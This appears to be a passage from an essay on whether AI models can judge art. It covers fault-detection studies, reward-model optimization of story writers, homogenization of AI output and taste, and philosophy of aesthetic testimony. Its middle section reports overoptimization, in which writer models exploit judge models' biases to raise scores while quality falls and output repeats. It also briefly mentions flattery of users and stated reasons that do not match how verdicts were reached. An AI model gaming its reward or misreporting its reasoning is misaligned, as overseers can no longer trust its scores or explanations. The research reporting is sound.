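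*Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) tests whether models can name the author of each passage and compares the results with the length of the author's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of fame. If critics rate two groups of passages equally without knowing who wrote them, but a model gives higher scores to the group whose authors it can identify, its scores probably reflect the authors' reputations.

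New works are the simplest test, because they have no reputation for a model to repeat. The reward models that Fein and colleagues trained did well on recent Reddit stories, so they must have been responding to something in the text, though not necessarily its quality.

### Can models detect faults?

Researchers can test a model's judgment by planting flaws in a story and checking whether the model finds them. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,300 stories, asking language models for feedback on each. The comments were specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed the biggest problem in the story and often misjudged when to criticize and when to praise.

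So the models could notice real features of a story but miss the most important ones. In Hume's terms, they may have lacked strong sense as well as delicacy, because deciding which fault does the most damage requires seeing how a story's parts fit together.

A model's reasoning can also mention a quality that hardly affects its score. DeepSeek R1's reasoning often praised the "precise vocabulary" of good passages, but replacing words with simpler ones lowered its scores less than any other change Moëll tested.

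For pictures, psychologists have used the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test since 1979. It has 50 pairs of abstract designs. The two designs in each pair are nearly identical, but one contains deliberate faults, and the person taking the test has to choose the better one. Yao and Qiu, in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, gave the test to five models that accept images, using five prompts.

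| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Adults (1979) | 70% |
| Children (1979) | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-VL-8B | 54.2% |
| Idefics2-8B | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.1% |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 46.8% |
| Moondream2 | 45.2% |

Each model gave between 210 and 250 usable answers, so the standard error is about three percentage points. None of the scores is clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing, and the differences between the models are probably due to chance. The wording of the prompt seemed to matter more. Nemotron scored 65.9% with one prompt and 38.8% with another, although each figure comes from at most 50 pairs.

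The five models have only about 2 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores don't show how the strongest current models would do. Yao and Qiu recommend testing larger ones. We can verify that someone altered one of the designs but not that the alteration made it worse, as with the key in Hume's barrel. The adults chose the altered design about three times in ten.

### Does a judge have to feel anything?

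Even a model that passed all these tests might not be a true judge, because Hume based his standard on feelings. The joint verdict of true judges has authority because those judges enjoyed the work. If a model feels nothing, it has no enjoyment to add. On a panel of critics, its verdict would only be a prediction of the other verdicts, so it shouldn't count as another vote.

The usual reply is that an instrument doesn't need to experience what it measures, just as a thermometer doesn't need to feel warm. A critic who had lost all pleasure in music through depression might still know which of two recordings her readers would love, and they would have good reason to keep reading her reviews. If we want to know which poem qualified judges would enjoy more, we need the model's answer to be reliable, whether or not it enjoyed the poem.

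This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the model a gauge of other people's judgments rather than a judge. A thermometer works on a new liquid because mercury expands regularly. A model's score, however, depends on patterns in how people responded to earlier works, and those patterns may not hold for a new kind of poem. A human critic can read the poem and find out how it affects her, while a model that feels nothing has to extrapolate from other people's responses.

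A critic who rereads a showy poem discovers its weakness by getting bored. A model without feelings can't get bored, so it would have to predict that people will. It might learn to do this well if its training data recorded how people felt on a third or fourth reading, but most preference data records a single quick choice.

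## Does optimising for a model's verdict make art and taste more alike?

If a chatbot overrates showy poems, it may give one poet bad advice. The mistake matters more when developers train a writing model to get high scores from that chatbot, because the writing model may then write for millions of people.

People who worry about optimising for a model's verdict often combine three claims: that works get worse, that works become more alike, and that audiences' tastes become more alike. Any of these could be true without the others. A thousand sonnets about the same sunset could all be excellent, and readers could still have very different tastes in poetry even if every new poem were similar.

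### Do the works get worse?

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other models as judges. For each prompt, the model being trained produced two stories, a judge picked one, and training made the model more likely to produce stories like the winner. Some judges gave only the letter of the story they chose, while others reasoned first.

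A larger judge, also a language model, served as the reference for quality. It was trained on the Reddit votes in LitBench and picked the more popular story in 79% of the pairs held back for testing. The smaller judges were trained on its verdicts.

The results are Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400))

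A 100-point rating lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91%. These percentages come from the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so only the gaps between ratings are meaningful.

On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges of the same size did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the reference judge rated the writers trained with answer-only judges higher. The best versions of those writers led by an average of 126 points, enough to win about two in three comparisons.

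In one run, a writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 from the reference judge, then fell to 501 over the next 140 training steps. Over the same steps, its rating from the training judge rose from 1808 to 1971. The training judge therefore favored the later version's stories over the earlier version's about 72% of the time, and the reference judge did so only about 15% of the time.

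Researchers call this overoptimization. A judge that learned from human stories may be reliable only for stories like those. Early in training, the writer may win most easily by writing better, but later it may gain more from features that the judge overrates. Raychev and colleagues didn't establish that this happened here, but it would explain why a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor guide to how good a writer it would train. One reasoning judge matched 79.2% of the reference judge's verdicts partway through its own training and 82.3% later, yet the earlier version trained the better writer.

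But stronger optimization didn't always hurt. With an answer-only judge, the writer's best rating rose from about 380 to 1,122 when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the writer close to its starting point.

No person rated the stories, so all of these ratings depend on the reference judge. It agreed with Reddit's votes 79% of the time on stories by people, but it may be much less reliable on stories that a model wrote to score well with a similar judge. It is also an answer-only judge from the same model family as the other judges, so it may share the biases of the answer-only ones. When the researchers had a different model compare the best stories from each side, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 pairs, nearly an even split. The fall from 803 to 501 shows that two models' verdicts diverged, but not whether readers would have found the later stories worse.

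The evidence of harm is clearer for image scorers. Optimising for one of them turned a requested unattractive face into an attractive one, and a viewer can see that mismatch without a reference judge.

Raychev and colleagues also checked how repetitive the stories were. In one setting, when the writer trained with an answer-only judge was at its highest-rated point, 94% of its stories had the same opening line. The reference judge was given only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize this repetition, which an editor reading all the stories would have noticed within minutes.

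### Why would the works become alike?

Part of the explanation is that developers usually maximize one score for everybody. Suppose two equally large groups of readers have opposite tastes, and rate three kinds of story out of ten:

| Story | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Traditional | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Bland | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A model that maximizes the average rating will write only bland stories. Every reader will rate them a 7, though each would have given some other story a 10.

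Pairwise choices don't produce this result with two groups, because half the readers choose the bland story over each alternative, so all three stories get equal scores. But suppose there are three equally large groups, each with its own favorite kind of story, and everyone ranks the bland story second. Two thirds of readers then choose the bland story over any given favorite, so its Bradley-Terry score is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. If the model starts out writing all four kinds equally often, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a bland story against each favorite by 2⁵, or 32. About 91% of the model's stories will then be bland.

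Experts and lay judges can disagree sharply, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon found with prompted AI writing. The 516 lay readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) went further and clearly preferred the AI writing. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would mostly learn the larger group's taste.

Variety can also shrink when readers have no preference. Suppose they like happy and sad endings equally, but the reward model scores happy endings 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a happy ending by e², or about 7.4, so a writing model that used each ending half the time before training will use the happy one 88% of the time afterwards.

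In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such errors. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and other AI judges. The scores matched the average ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally, and among answers that people disagreed about. Some of this drop is inevitable, since answers with nearly equal ratings leave little difference for a model to predict. But training on the scores can still amplify meaningless differences between them.

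Raters may also like typical work. The evidence is indirect. The crowd in Saakyan and colleagues' study gave originality little weight, and the photographs that most divided voters on a contest site were often unconventional. An unusual work that half the voters love can get the same average score as one that everybody finds adequate. Developers who then discard pairs on which raters disagree remove many of the choices that show how much some people love the unusual work.

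Finally, models increasingly learn from one another's output. If 1% of a model's stories are in a particular style, and a developer trains the next model on 100 of its stories, there is a 37% chance that none will be in that style. A model trained without examples of the style is unlikely to pass it on. Some critics call this cycle "AI cannibalism". Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, describes the worry about it and says developers need to keep adding new and varied human work. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared or AI-written training data may explain why different companies' models resemble one another, but they didn't test this.

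### How much variety is missing?

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared the plots of stories written by people and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The study used 44 prompts from Reddit, each with two popular stories by people, and every model wrote two more stories for each prompt. In each comparison, a judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot.

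People made the first 100 comparisons, judging which of two stories was more similar to a given story. When the given story was by a model, they chose a different model's story over a human's 91% of the time. The researchers then made more than 50,000 comparisons with an automatic method, which had matched people's choices in 82% of the first 100. When the given story was by a model, the method rated the human's story as more similar only 9% to 17% of the time.

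More surprisingly, human stories were also more like the models' stories than like each other. Given a human story, the automatic method judged another person's story to be more similar than a model's only 31% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel think the strongest models write something close to an average story. Such a story could resemble many different human stories, just as the center of a circle is closer to any point on the edge than most other edge points are.

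A model's stories were also very similar to one another, but comparing them with the human stories is less fair, because the human stories came from different authors, and one novelist's books are often alike too. The similarity between stories from different companies' models is more worrying, since a reader can't avoid it by switching chatbots.

Preference training seems to be partly responsible for the sameness. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, released versions from several stages of its training. Of the ten models, the version from before preference training repeated its own plots least. Making its word choices more random also made its stories more varied, but doing the same to the versions that had been through preference training had little effect. Even the earlier version's stories were rarely closer to a person's than to another model's, so some of the sameness must have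 another cause.

Jiang and colleagues found similar repetition in shorter texts. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Two models in the same family produced an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

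In their best-known example, Jiang's team asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses that Jiang's team shared with them. They found that 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving, and that dozens of rarer images also appeared. Finding one dominant metaphor instead of two doesn't make the models look more imaginative.

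Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that two answers to the same request will always be somewhat similar. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity 20% to 32% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so 61% of the time, which is two to three times as often, but a comparison with unrelated texts makes the difference look much larger. There is also no reliable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few in a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also choose that metaphor often. Thennal D K and Hatzel's study is stronger on this point because it includes human stories.

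Asking models for variety helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, but the new stories were still much closer to other models' stories than to people's.

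### What happens when people write with AI?

An early experiment found that AI help can improve each story while making the stories more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, some for up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

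Stories by writers with access to five GPT-4 ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which here meant suitability for readers and publication. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. But access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the others by 0.87 points, about 11% of the range among unaided stories, and access to five raised it by 0.72 points. So an individual writer had good reason to use GPT-4, even though the collection became less varied.

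Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how this changes as more people use the same AI. If a share x of writers use it, the average difference between two randomly chosen stories is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

Suppose the average difference is 0.6 between two unaided stories, 0.2 between two AI-assisted ones, and 0.7 between one of each. If a quarter of writers use the AI, variety, measured as the average difference between any two stories, rises slightly from 0.60 to 0.61, because AI-assisted stories differ more from unaided ones than unaided ones differ from each other. If half use it, variety falls to 0.55, and if everybody does, to 0.20. A few writers using AI may therefore add variety even if universal use would remove most of it.

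The loss of variety depends partly on how people use AI. Nguyen and colleagues collected very short stories and scientific hypotheses from people working with AI in different ways, then mixed them to simulate different levels of use. As use of a single model increased, quality generally rose and variety generally fell, most steeply when people copied the AI's text. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the stories, variety was only slightly below the human-only level. Drawing on five models and many invented personas also helped preserve variety in most cases. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a similar benefit from ten personas in an extension of Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

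None of these writers was trying to please an AI critic. A novelist who revises each chapter until a chatbot gives it a 9 might lose more of what makes the book distinctive, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Do audiences' tastes converge?

There is much less evidence about whether AI changes audiences' taste. To show that it does, researchers would have to measure what people like before and after they see AI works, ratings or recommendations, and the studies above didn't do this.

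Two large studies show what people like now, but not whether anyone's taste has changed. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen and Zhu (2026) analyzed an online quiz in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and named a favorite. In every group, from the most hostile to AI art to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths chose an AI picture that they thought a person had made. This suggests that people who dislike AI art can't easily avoid its influence. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that viewers preferred unlabeled AI pictures to human paintings in a similar style.

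Optimising for a model's verdict would most plausibly make people's tastes more alike through familiarity. Cutting's students lost their preference for better-known pictures after briefly seeing the rarer ones a few times. But repetition can also bore people. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* reports that, with repetition, liking tends to fall in studies where people judge a picture each time they see it, and to rise where they just look and give their opinion later. People scrolling past AI pictures are mostly just looking, so repetition seems more likely to increase their liking than to bore them.

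Seeing something repeatedly may also influence people more than being advised to choose it. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* describes experiments by Agudo and Matute in which an algorithm's open recommendations affected people's choice of politicians but not of dates. Showing some potential dates more often did affect whom people preferred. If art is like dating in this respect, an app that keeps showing glossy pictures could affect taste more than a chatbot that praises them. This is a guess based on one study that wasn't about art.

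A 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that people's creative work remained more uniform after they stopped using AI. This doesn't show that their taste changed, because a writer can pick up a habit without coming to like it in other people's books.

Taste could also move away from AI's style. Arielli points out that writers may avoid words such as "delve" because they sound like a chatbot, and that craftspeople may leave irregularities visible to show that a person made the work. If enough people react this way, AI's polished style could go out of fashion because it is so common.

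A good experiment would randomly assign people to see either mostly AI pictures or a wide range of human ones for months. Everyone would then rate the same unfamiliar human works. If ratings differed less from person to person in the AI group, that group's tastes would have converged. Average ratings alone couldn't show this, because a group's average can stay the same while its members' tastes become more alike.

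### Would it be bad if they did?

The philosopher Alexander Nehamas argues in *Only a Promise of Happiness* (2007) that a world where everyone loved the same things would be desolate, however good those things were. He thinks that what we find beautiful helps make each of us a distinct person, so people who all shared one taste would be less distinct from one another.

Riggle's example of Oliver, who fears losing his love of Proust and Radiohead, supports a narrower conclusion. Oliver has reason to protect a taste that is part of who he is, but he would lose nothing if a million other people shared it. On Riggle's view, replacing people's tastes would be harmful even if the new tastes all differed from one another.

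Followers of Hume can reply that some convergence is a sign of good judgment. If practice leads a thousand readers to see that Milton is better than Ogilby, they agree more than they did before, and that is an improvement. Hume also leaves room for different favorites, since readers could agree that Ovid and Tacitus are both excellent and still differ over which they prefer.

This is a good reply to Nehamas, at least about merit, but it supports only convergence that comes from better judgment. Readers who agree because they all saw the same model's scores provide little more evidence than the model does alone. Hume's own theory also depends on variety, because critics can't practise comparison if the works are all alike, and lasting admiration is weaker evidence of merit if every generation learned its taste from the same source.

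Variety is also useful because critics make mistakes. A writing model trained to please the critics of Hume's day would have produced many essays in the style of Addison and nothing like *The Pilgrim's Progress*, which most critics now prefer. If we aren't sure which standard is right, we should keep making some works that our best current judges dislike.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different worry, which he calls value capture. People start with rich and subtle values, then come across a simplified version of them, usually a number, and let it guide them instead. For example, someone might start walking for their health and end up caring only about their daily step count.

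Suppose a poet breaks her lines in odd places to make the reader hesitate. An app scores the poem 7.2, and the score rises to 7.8 when she makes the lines regular. If she revises this way for a year, she may stop asking what a line break is for. Even if the app is right that most readers prefer the regular version, she would have given up her own reason for the line breaks to raise a score that doesn't account for it.

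Nguyen describes a danger but does not measure how often it occurs. Artists have long faced sales figures, prizes and reviews, and many have ignored them. An AI score may be harder to ignore because it arrives after every draft, when the poet can still change the poem.

### Would a personal critic help?

The obvious way to avoid a single average score is to use several reward models. If each of the two groups in the first example had its own model, every reader would get a 10 instead of a 7. Leder and colleagues found that most taste in abstract art is private, which suggests that a separate model for each person could do even better. Researchers have already fitted image scorers to individual users, but each user has to supply enough choices for the scorer to learn from.

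Group models need less data from each reader, but someone has to decide what the groups are. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) sorted readers into two clusters by which story features predicted their ratings. Most lay readers fell into one cluster, while a set of readers that included writing students split more evenly. The method always produces as many clusters as the researcher asks for, so this doesn't show that readers naturally fall into two kinds. A writing student assigned to the wrong cluster would get advice meant for other readers.

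Personal models could also increase variety across a population while reducing it for each person. If ten readers each see a different single style, two works chosen at random from everything they see will differ in style about 90% of the time. The figure is the same if every reader sees an equal mix of all ten styles, so measuring variety across the whole group wouldn't reveal that each reader in the first case sees only one. Arielli calls this narrowing an aesthetic echo chamber, and adds that people would lose the culture they build by sharing works.

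A personal model can also confine readers to their current tastes. If it shows a reader only works it predicts she will like, her later choices will all be among similar works, and its data will contain no evidence that she might have loved something else.

Suppose a listener would always rate familiar pop songs 7 out of 10. She would rate the first ten modern jazz pieces she heard 4, and every one after that 9. A model that always maximizes her next rating will play only pop, for a total of 350 points over 50 pieces. If it played only jazz, the first ten pieces would total 40 points and the other forty 360, for a total of 400.

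To recommend the jazz, a model would need to optimise for the whole year instead of the next song. It would also need evidence that jazz grows on listeners like her, which means following people through the ten pieces they didn't enjoy, because a record of quick choices would show only that they disliked jazz.

Developers could reserve some recommendations for unfamiliar work, which would at least test the model's assumptions about a listener. They could also let her choose whose taste to follow. She might ask for what people who have listened to jazz for twenty years would play to a beginner, and go back to recommendations based on her own taste if she still hated jazz after ten pieces.

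## Is it reasonable to take an AI's word that a work is good?

If a listener sits through ten jazz pieces she dislikes because an app predicts that she will come to love jazz, she is trusting the app over her own judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to trust even another person this way. They are debating aesthetic testimony, which is a statement that a work has some merit or fault, made by a speaker who invites others to believe it on their word. The debate is mostly about pure testimony, which gives a verdict without reasons. "That's a beautiful poem" is pure testimony, but adding "because the last line echoes the first" gives the listener something to check.

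The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the debate to Kant, who wrote that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, "a hundred voices all highly praising it" will not force him to agree. Kant thinks the praise shows the man that the poem has pleased other people but proves nothing about its beauty.

That is hard to reconcile with Kant's view that a person who calls a thing beautiful demands everyone's agreement. Hopkins (2000), in *Beauty and Testimony*, asks why a critic's pleasure would justify the demand that you agree but not justify you in agreeing. Judgments of beauty rest on a personal response, but so do judgments of color, and we accept those from other people. We judge that a sweater is red by how it looks to us, yet we believe a friend who says over the phone that it is red. So the role of personal response isn't enough to explain the difference.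 We might distrust a friend's praise of a poem because the friend's pleasure could have the wrong source, such as pride in a poet from the same country, but Hopkins points out that we can be just as wrong about the source of our own pleasure.

### Why not take someone's word for it?

Pessimists about aesthetic testimony think we can't legitimately form aesthetic judgments by relying on what others tell us. Many of them accept the acquaintance principle, which the British philosopher Richard Wollheim stated in 1980. He held that people must experience a work for themselves before they judge its aesthetic value and that, with rare exceptions, one person can't pass such a judgment on to another. Most defenders of the principle now accept a good photograph or recording as a substitute for the work.

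The best evidence against taking someone's word that a work is good is that doing so seems strange in some cases. The philosopher Alison Hills gives an example in which the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films of all time. Hills thinks it would be odd for Evelyn to form a confident opinion that the film is excellent just because the editor said so. It also sounds wrong to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing if you have never seen it, but nobody minds if you say that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal without having been there.

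Pessimists disagree about what has gone wrong in these cases. Some think testimony can't provide aesthetic knowledge. One argument starts from Sibley's point that no list of non-aesthetic features guarantees an aesthetic quality. Every graceful dance is graceful in its own way, so perhaps you don't understand the claim that a dance is graceful until you have seen it. Malcolm Budd replies that you can understand the claim that a door is green without having seen its exact shade.

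Hopkins later defended another kind of pessimism. He accepts that testimony can make aesthetic knowledge available, but thinks a further rule stops us from using it. One candidate is that you have a right to an aesthetic belief only if you grasp the aesthetic grounds for it. Under this rule, Evelyn shouldn't adopt her editor's opinion even if the editor is perfectly reliable. More accurate testimony therefore wouldn't answer Hopkins's objection, though it might satisfy someone who doubts that testimony gives knowledge.

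Hopkins makes an exception for choosing a film. Nobody has time to see everything that is showing, so it is fine to rely on a friend. But once Hopkins has seen the film himself, he thinks the friend's view "should count for nothing" in his assessment of it.

### The optimists' replies

Optimists think that taking someone's word about art can be legitimate, and they try to explain why it often seems wrong. Aaron Meskin thinks it seems wrong because most people's judgments of art are unreliable. Some praise art out of snobbery, and many don't know enough about it. Robson thinks people refuse to take others' word partly because they overrate their own taste.

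Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, takes a case from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Cordelia is a hard-working young violinist with no real talent, who succeeds with undiscriminating audiences because she will do anything to please them. Her teacher, Miss Beevor, is equally untalented and believes Cordelia is a genius. Miss Beevor takes her to play for Hans Fechter, a famous violin teacher. Her playing angers him, and he says people should be punished for encouraging such students. Fileva thinks a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would conclude Cordelia isn't a genius, simply because Fechter is better qualified to judge. Some pessimists, however, think Miss Beevor should keep her opinion until she can hear the faults herself.

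The case is persuasive, but it only supports deferring to better judges. If a stranger says it is raining, we usually believe it unless we look out of the window and see sunshine. With art, by contrast, Fileva thinks we have no good reason to trust a random person's verdict, but we can defer to someone better qualified even after forming our own view. Hopkins's filmgoer can ignore the friend's opinion because the friend is probably no better a judge.

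Fileva's example about originality is especially strong. A reader who finds a story original should give up that opinion if someone who knows the genre says writers have used the same idea for decades, however fresh the story felt.

Fileva argues that people resist deferring to experts about art because it is often against their interests. Most of us mainly want to find art we enjoy, and learning that our favorite novels are mediocre could spoil them. We also like to think we have good taste. One well-known author was offended that Netflix kept suggesting popular shows instead of films by Pasolini, then admitted that the suggestions matched what he had been watching. These are practical reasons for not asking an expert, and they no longer apply when someone else depends on the answer, as Cordelia does.

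Fileva also allows people to reject a verdict that seems utterly baffling, as some visitors did when the Tate gallery exhibited a pile of bricks. They can still generally trust other people's verdicts, just as someone can trust people about the weather without believing a person who says it is raining cucumbers.

### What people use testimony for

In *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2017) argues that the two sides have considered too few cases. He imagines Tim, who has heard a jazz album a few times and dislikes it. Tim's friend Jane, a jazz musician whose taste he admires, says that he is missing its brilliance, so he buys a copy and listens seriously. This seems sensible, but it would be strange for Tim to declare the album brilliant before he could hear its brilliance himself.

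In another of Nguyen's cases, a parent can't hear anything worthwhile in rap, but their child wants to study it. A professor of music theory says that rap is complex and valuable, and the parent pays for the classes. Hopkins's exception for choosing a film doesn't explain this case, because the parent has heard plenty of rap and still defers to the professor.

In Nguyen's most puzzling pair of cases, experts agree that a Turner painting is beautiful, but the buyer has studied it for a long time and feels nothing. It seems absurd for the buyer to hang it in their bedroom for the rest of their life on the experts' word, but reasonable to hang it in a museum they run. If the only problem were finding reliable experts, as Meskin suggests, both decisions should be equally doubtful.

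Nguyen suggests that experts can tell us that a painting *merits* being found beautiful, but that we can't know it *is* beautiful without feeling it. A simpler explanation of the bedroom case, close to one of Budd's, is that people hang pictures in their bedrooms to enjoy them, and testimony can't give them that enjoyment. Optimists already accept this, so the case doesn't show that the buyer lacks knowledge.

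Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, compares appreciating art to playing a game. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line but refuses to take a taxi, because the point is to run there. A person looking at a painting likewise tries to judge it correctly, but the point is to look, interpret and feel for themselves. Copying an expert's verdict would give them the right answer without that activity. The rule against copying applies only to people playing the game. Race organizers may take taxis, and curators and school boards may rely on experts because their goal is to get the right answer.

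Fileva objects that people who do a crossword accept the printed solution afterwards, whereas people who disagree with a critic often go on disagreeing. Nguyen might reply that we also enjoy arguing about art, so our customs keep the argument going. That seems true of conversations about films, but it wouldn't justify Miss Beevor in continuing to encourage Cordelia.

### The test of time depends on testimony

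Robson points out that many people trust the test of time but distrust aesthetic testimony, and that these two beliefs don't fit together. Our only evidence that critics in past centuries admired Homer is what they said or what others reported about them. If the testimony of a hundred people can't justify us in believing that a poem is good, it isn't clear why testimony from twenty centuries should.

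The philosopher Anthony Savile's view might let us avoid relying on testimony. He thinks a work passes the test of time by holding people's attention for reasons that bear on its value as art. Robson replies with the example of William McGonagall, a Victorian poet whose verses about a railway disaster are still in print because they are so bad. To tell McGonagall's case from Dante's, we need to know what people thought of their work, so we have to rely on testimony again.

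Robson would keep the test of time and give up the pessimism. Someone who has never read Shakespeare or heard Beethoven surely knows something about how good they are. A pessimist can answer that this person knows only their reputation, much as "Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world" is best understood as a report of what people said about her. But if centuries of praise are evidence only of reputation, we can't use them to pick out good works, and Windsor's defense of Hume loses its starting point.

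### Is an AI a witness?

These arguments are about human speakers, and applying them to an AI takes steps that their proponents might not accept. Nguyen does remark in passing that a machine-learning system could justifiably predict which action movies will be awesome. The other applications below extend the debate.

The acquaintance principle raises the question of whether a model has any first-hand experience of a work. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, separates two requirements that help answer it. The first is acquaintance with the object or a good enough substitute. The second is acquaintance with the aesthetic property, such as elegance or solemnity, which a person gets by experiencing it in that object or elsewhere. Sauchelli thinks we should trust a critic's verdicts on horror films less if we learn the critic has never felt what they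 make people feel.

When a user pastes a poem into a chatbot, the model receives every word, so it has access to more of the poem than a critic who skimmed it. When a user only names a novel, the model may rely on the novel, reviews of it or both, and the user can't easily tell which. In either case, a model that feels nothing has never experienced solemnity or dread, so it fails Sauchelli's requirement that a judge have experienced such properties.

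If a model has no feelings, that is a reason to distrust its judgment of art, but a good record can outweigh it, just as we can trust a thermometer that feels no warmth. Such a model can't speak from experience about a poem's beauty, but its verdict could still be useful as a summary of what people with that experience have said, or as an instrument reading.

How far we should trust an AI's word that a work is good depends partly on whether critics have already judged the work. A chatbot asked whether *Middlemarch* is a great novel can draw on more than a century of criticism, so its answer is mostly a summary and about as trustworthy as the critics behind it. There are no verdicts to summarize for a poem written this morning. We should treat a reward model's score for that poem as an instrument reading, and trust it only as far as the model's record on similar poems supports.

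Some philosophers think that testimony requires a speaker who takes responsibility for its truth. Robson disagrees, but if they are right, an AI's verdict probably isn't testimony. Most pessimists would still object to relying on it, because they also object to inferring a work's beauty from other works. In Nguyen's example, a visitor who has admired forty of Monet's late water lily paintings declares the forty-first fantastic without looking at it. A reward model does something similar whenever it scores a new poem.

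### Which objections still apply?

Meskin's worry about snobbery applies less to chatbots, which don't praise difficult novels to impress anyone, but flattery of the user partly replaces snobbery as a problem. His worry about ignorance also applies less, because a model trained on thousands of detective stories is well placed to recognize an old plot twist. Originality is therefore one of the more promising qualities on which to take an AI's word, though less so for literatures missing from the training data.

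Another objection, from Rebecca Wallbank, is that we usually can't tell how reliable someone is when they tell us a work is good. If a friend recommends ten films and you love them all, you have learned that you share the friend's taste, but not whether that taste is good. Researchers can test a model on thousands of works, which can give it a much longer record than any friend has. But that record still shows only how well the model's judgments match those of the people who judged the same works.

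Asking for reasons matters more when the critic is an AI. Nguyen notes that we expect critics to point to the features that make a work elegant or clumsy, and that we lose respect for those who can't. A chatbot can always give such reasons, but Haverals and Martin's experiments suggest that those reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

Trusting a friend's judgment about art can bring you closer, and the friend may feel hurt if you refuse. This gives some people a reason to accept a friend's word that they don't have with a chatbot. Some philosophers also worry that relying on other people's judgments stunts our own taste, as giving a child a calculator may stop the child from learning arithmetic. The worry is greater with a chatbot because it is always available. The same philosophers accept, though, that beginners may need some help.

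Nguyen's point about judging for ourselves applies however accurate the model is. Someone who accepts its verdict hasn't judged the work, just as a runner who takes a taxi to the finish hasn't run the marathon. A perfectly accurate model wouldn't satisfy Hopkins's rule either, because a number doesn't help anyone grasp why a poem is good.

### Choosing what to read

Even most pessimists allow people to choose a book on someone else's recommendation, and this extends easily to a model's recommendation. The reader needs a prediction that she will be glad she read the book, which she can check by reading it, because she isn't yet claiming that the book is good.

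Calibration matters here because reading takes time. Suppose a novel takes 30 hours to read, and a reader values a novel she loves at 50 hours of her time and a disappointing one at nothing. She should start it only if her chance of loving it is at least 60%. If a model gives her an 80% chance and is calibrated for readers like her, the novel is worth 40 hours on average, and she should read it. If such readers love only half of the novels that the model rates at 80%, it is worth 25 hours on average, and she should skip it.

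A reader who has already decided to read one of two equally long novels only needs to know which is more likely to be good, so a model that exaggerates both chances equally does no harm. Choosing between novels and deciding whether to read one at all both depend on resolution, since a model that gives every novel the same chance can't help her with either.

A reader who wants a book that suits her taste doesn't need the model's reasons, though they might save her from a book about a subject she hates. Wallbank objects that a record of matching her taste can't prove that the model recognizes quality, but that doesn't matter much when she is only looking for a match.

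### Believing that an unread novel is great

Suppose the reader doesn't plan to read the novel and asks the chatbot only whether it is great. If the novel is *Middlemarch*, Robson's argument supports believing the answer, as long as the chatbot reports the critics accurately. She can check that by asking who praised the book and looking up what a few of them wrote.

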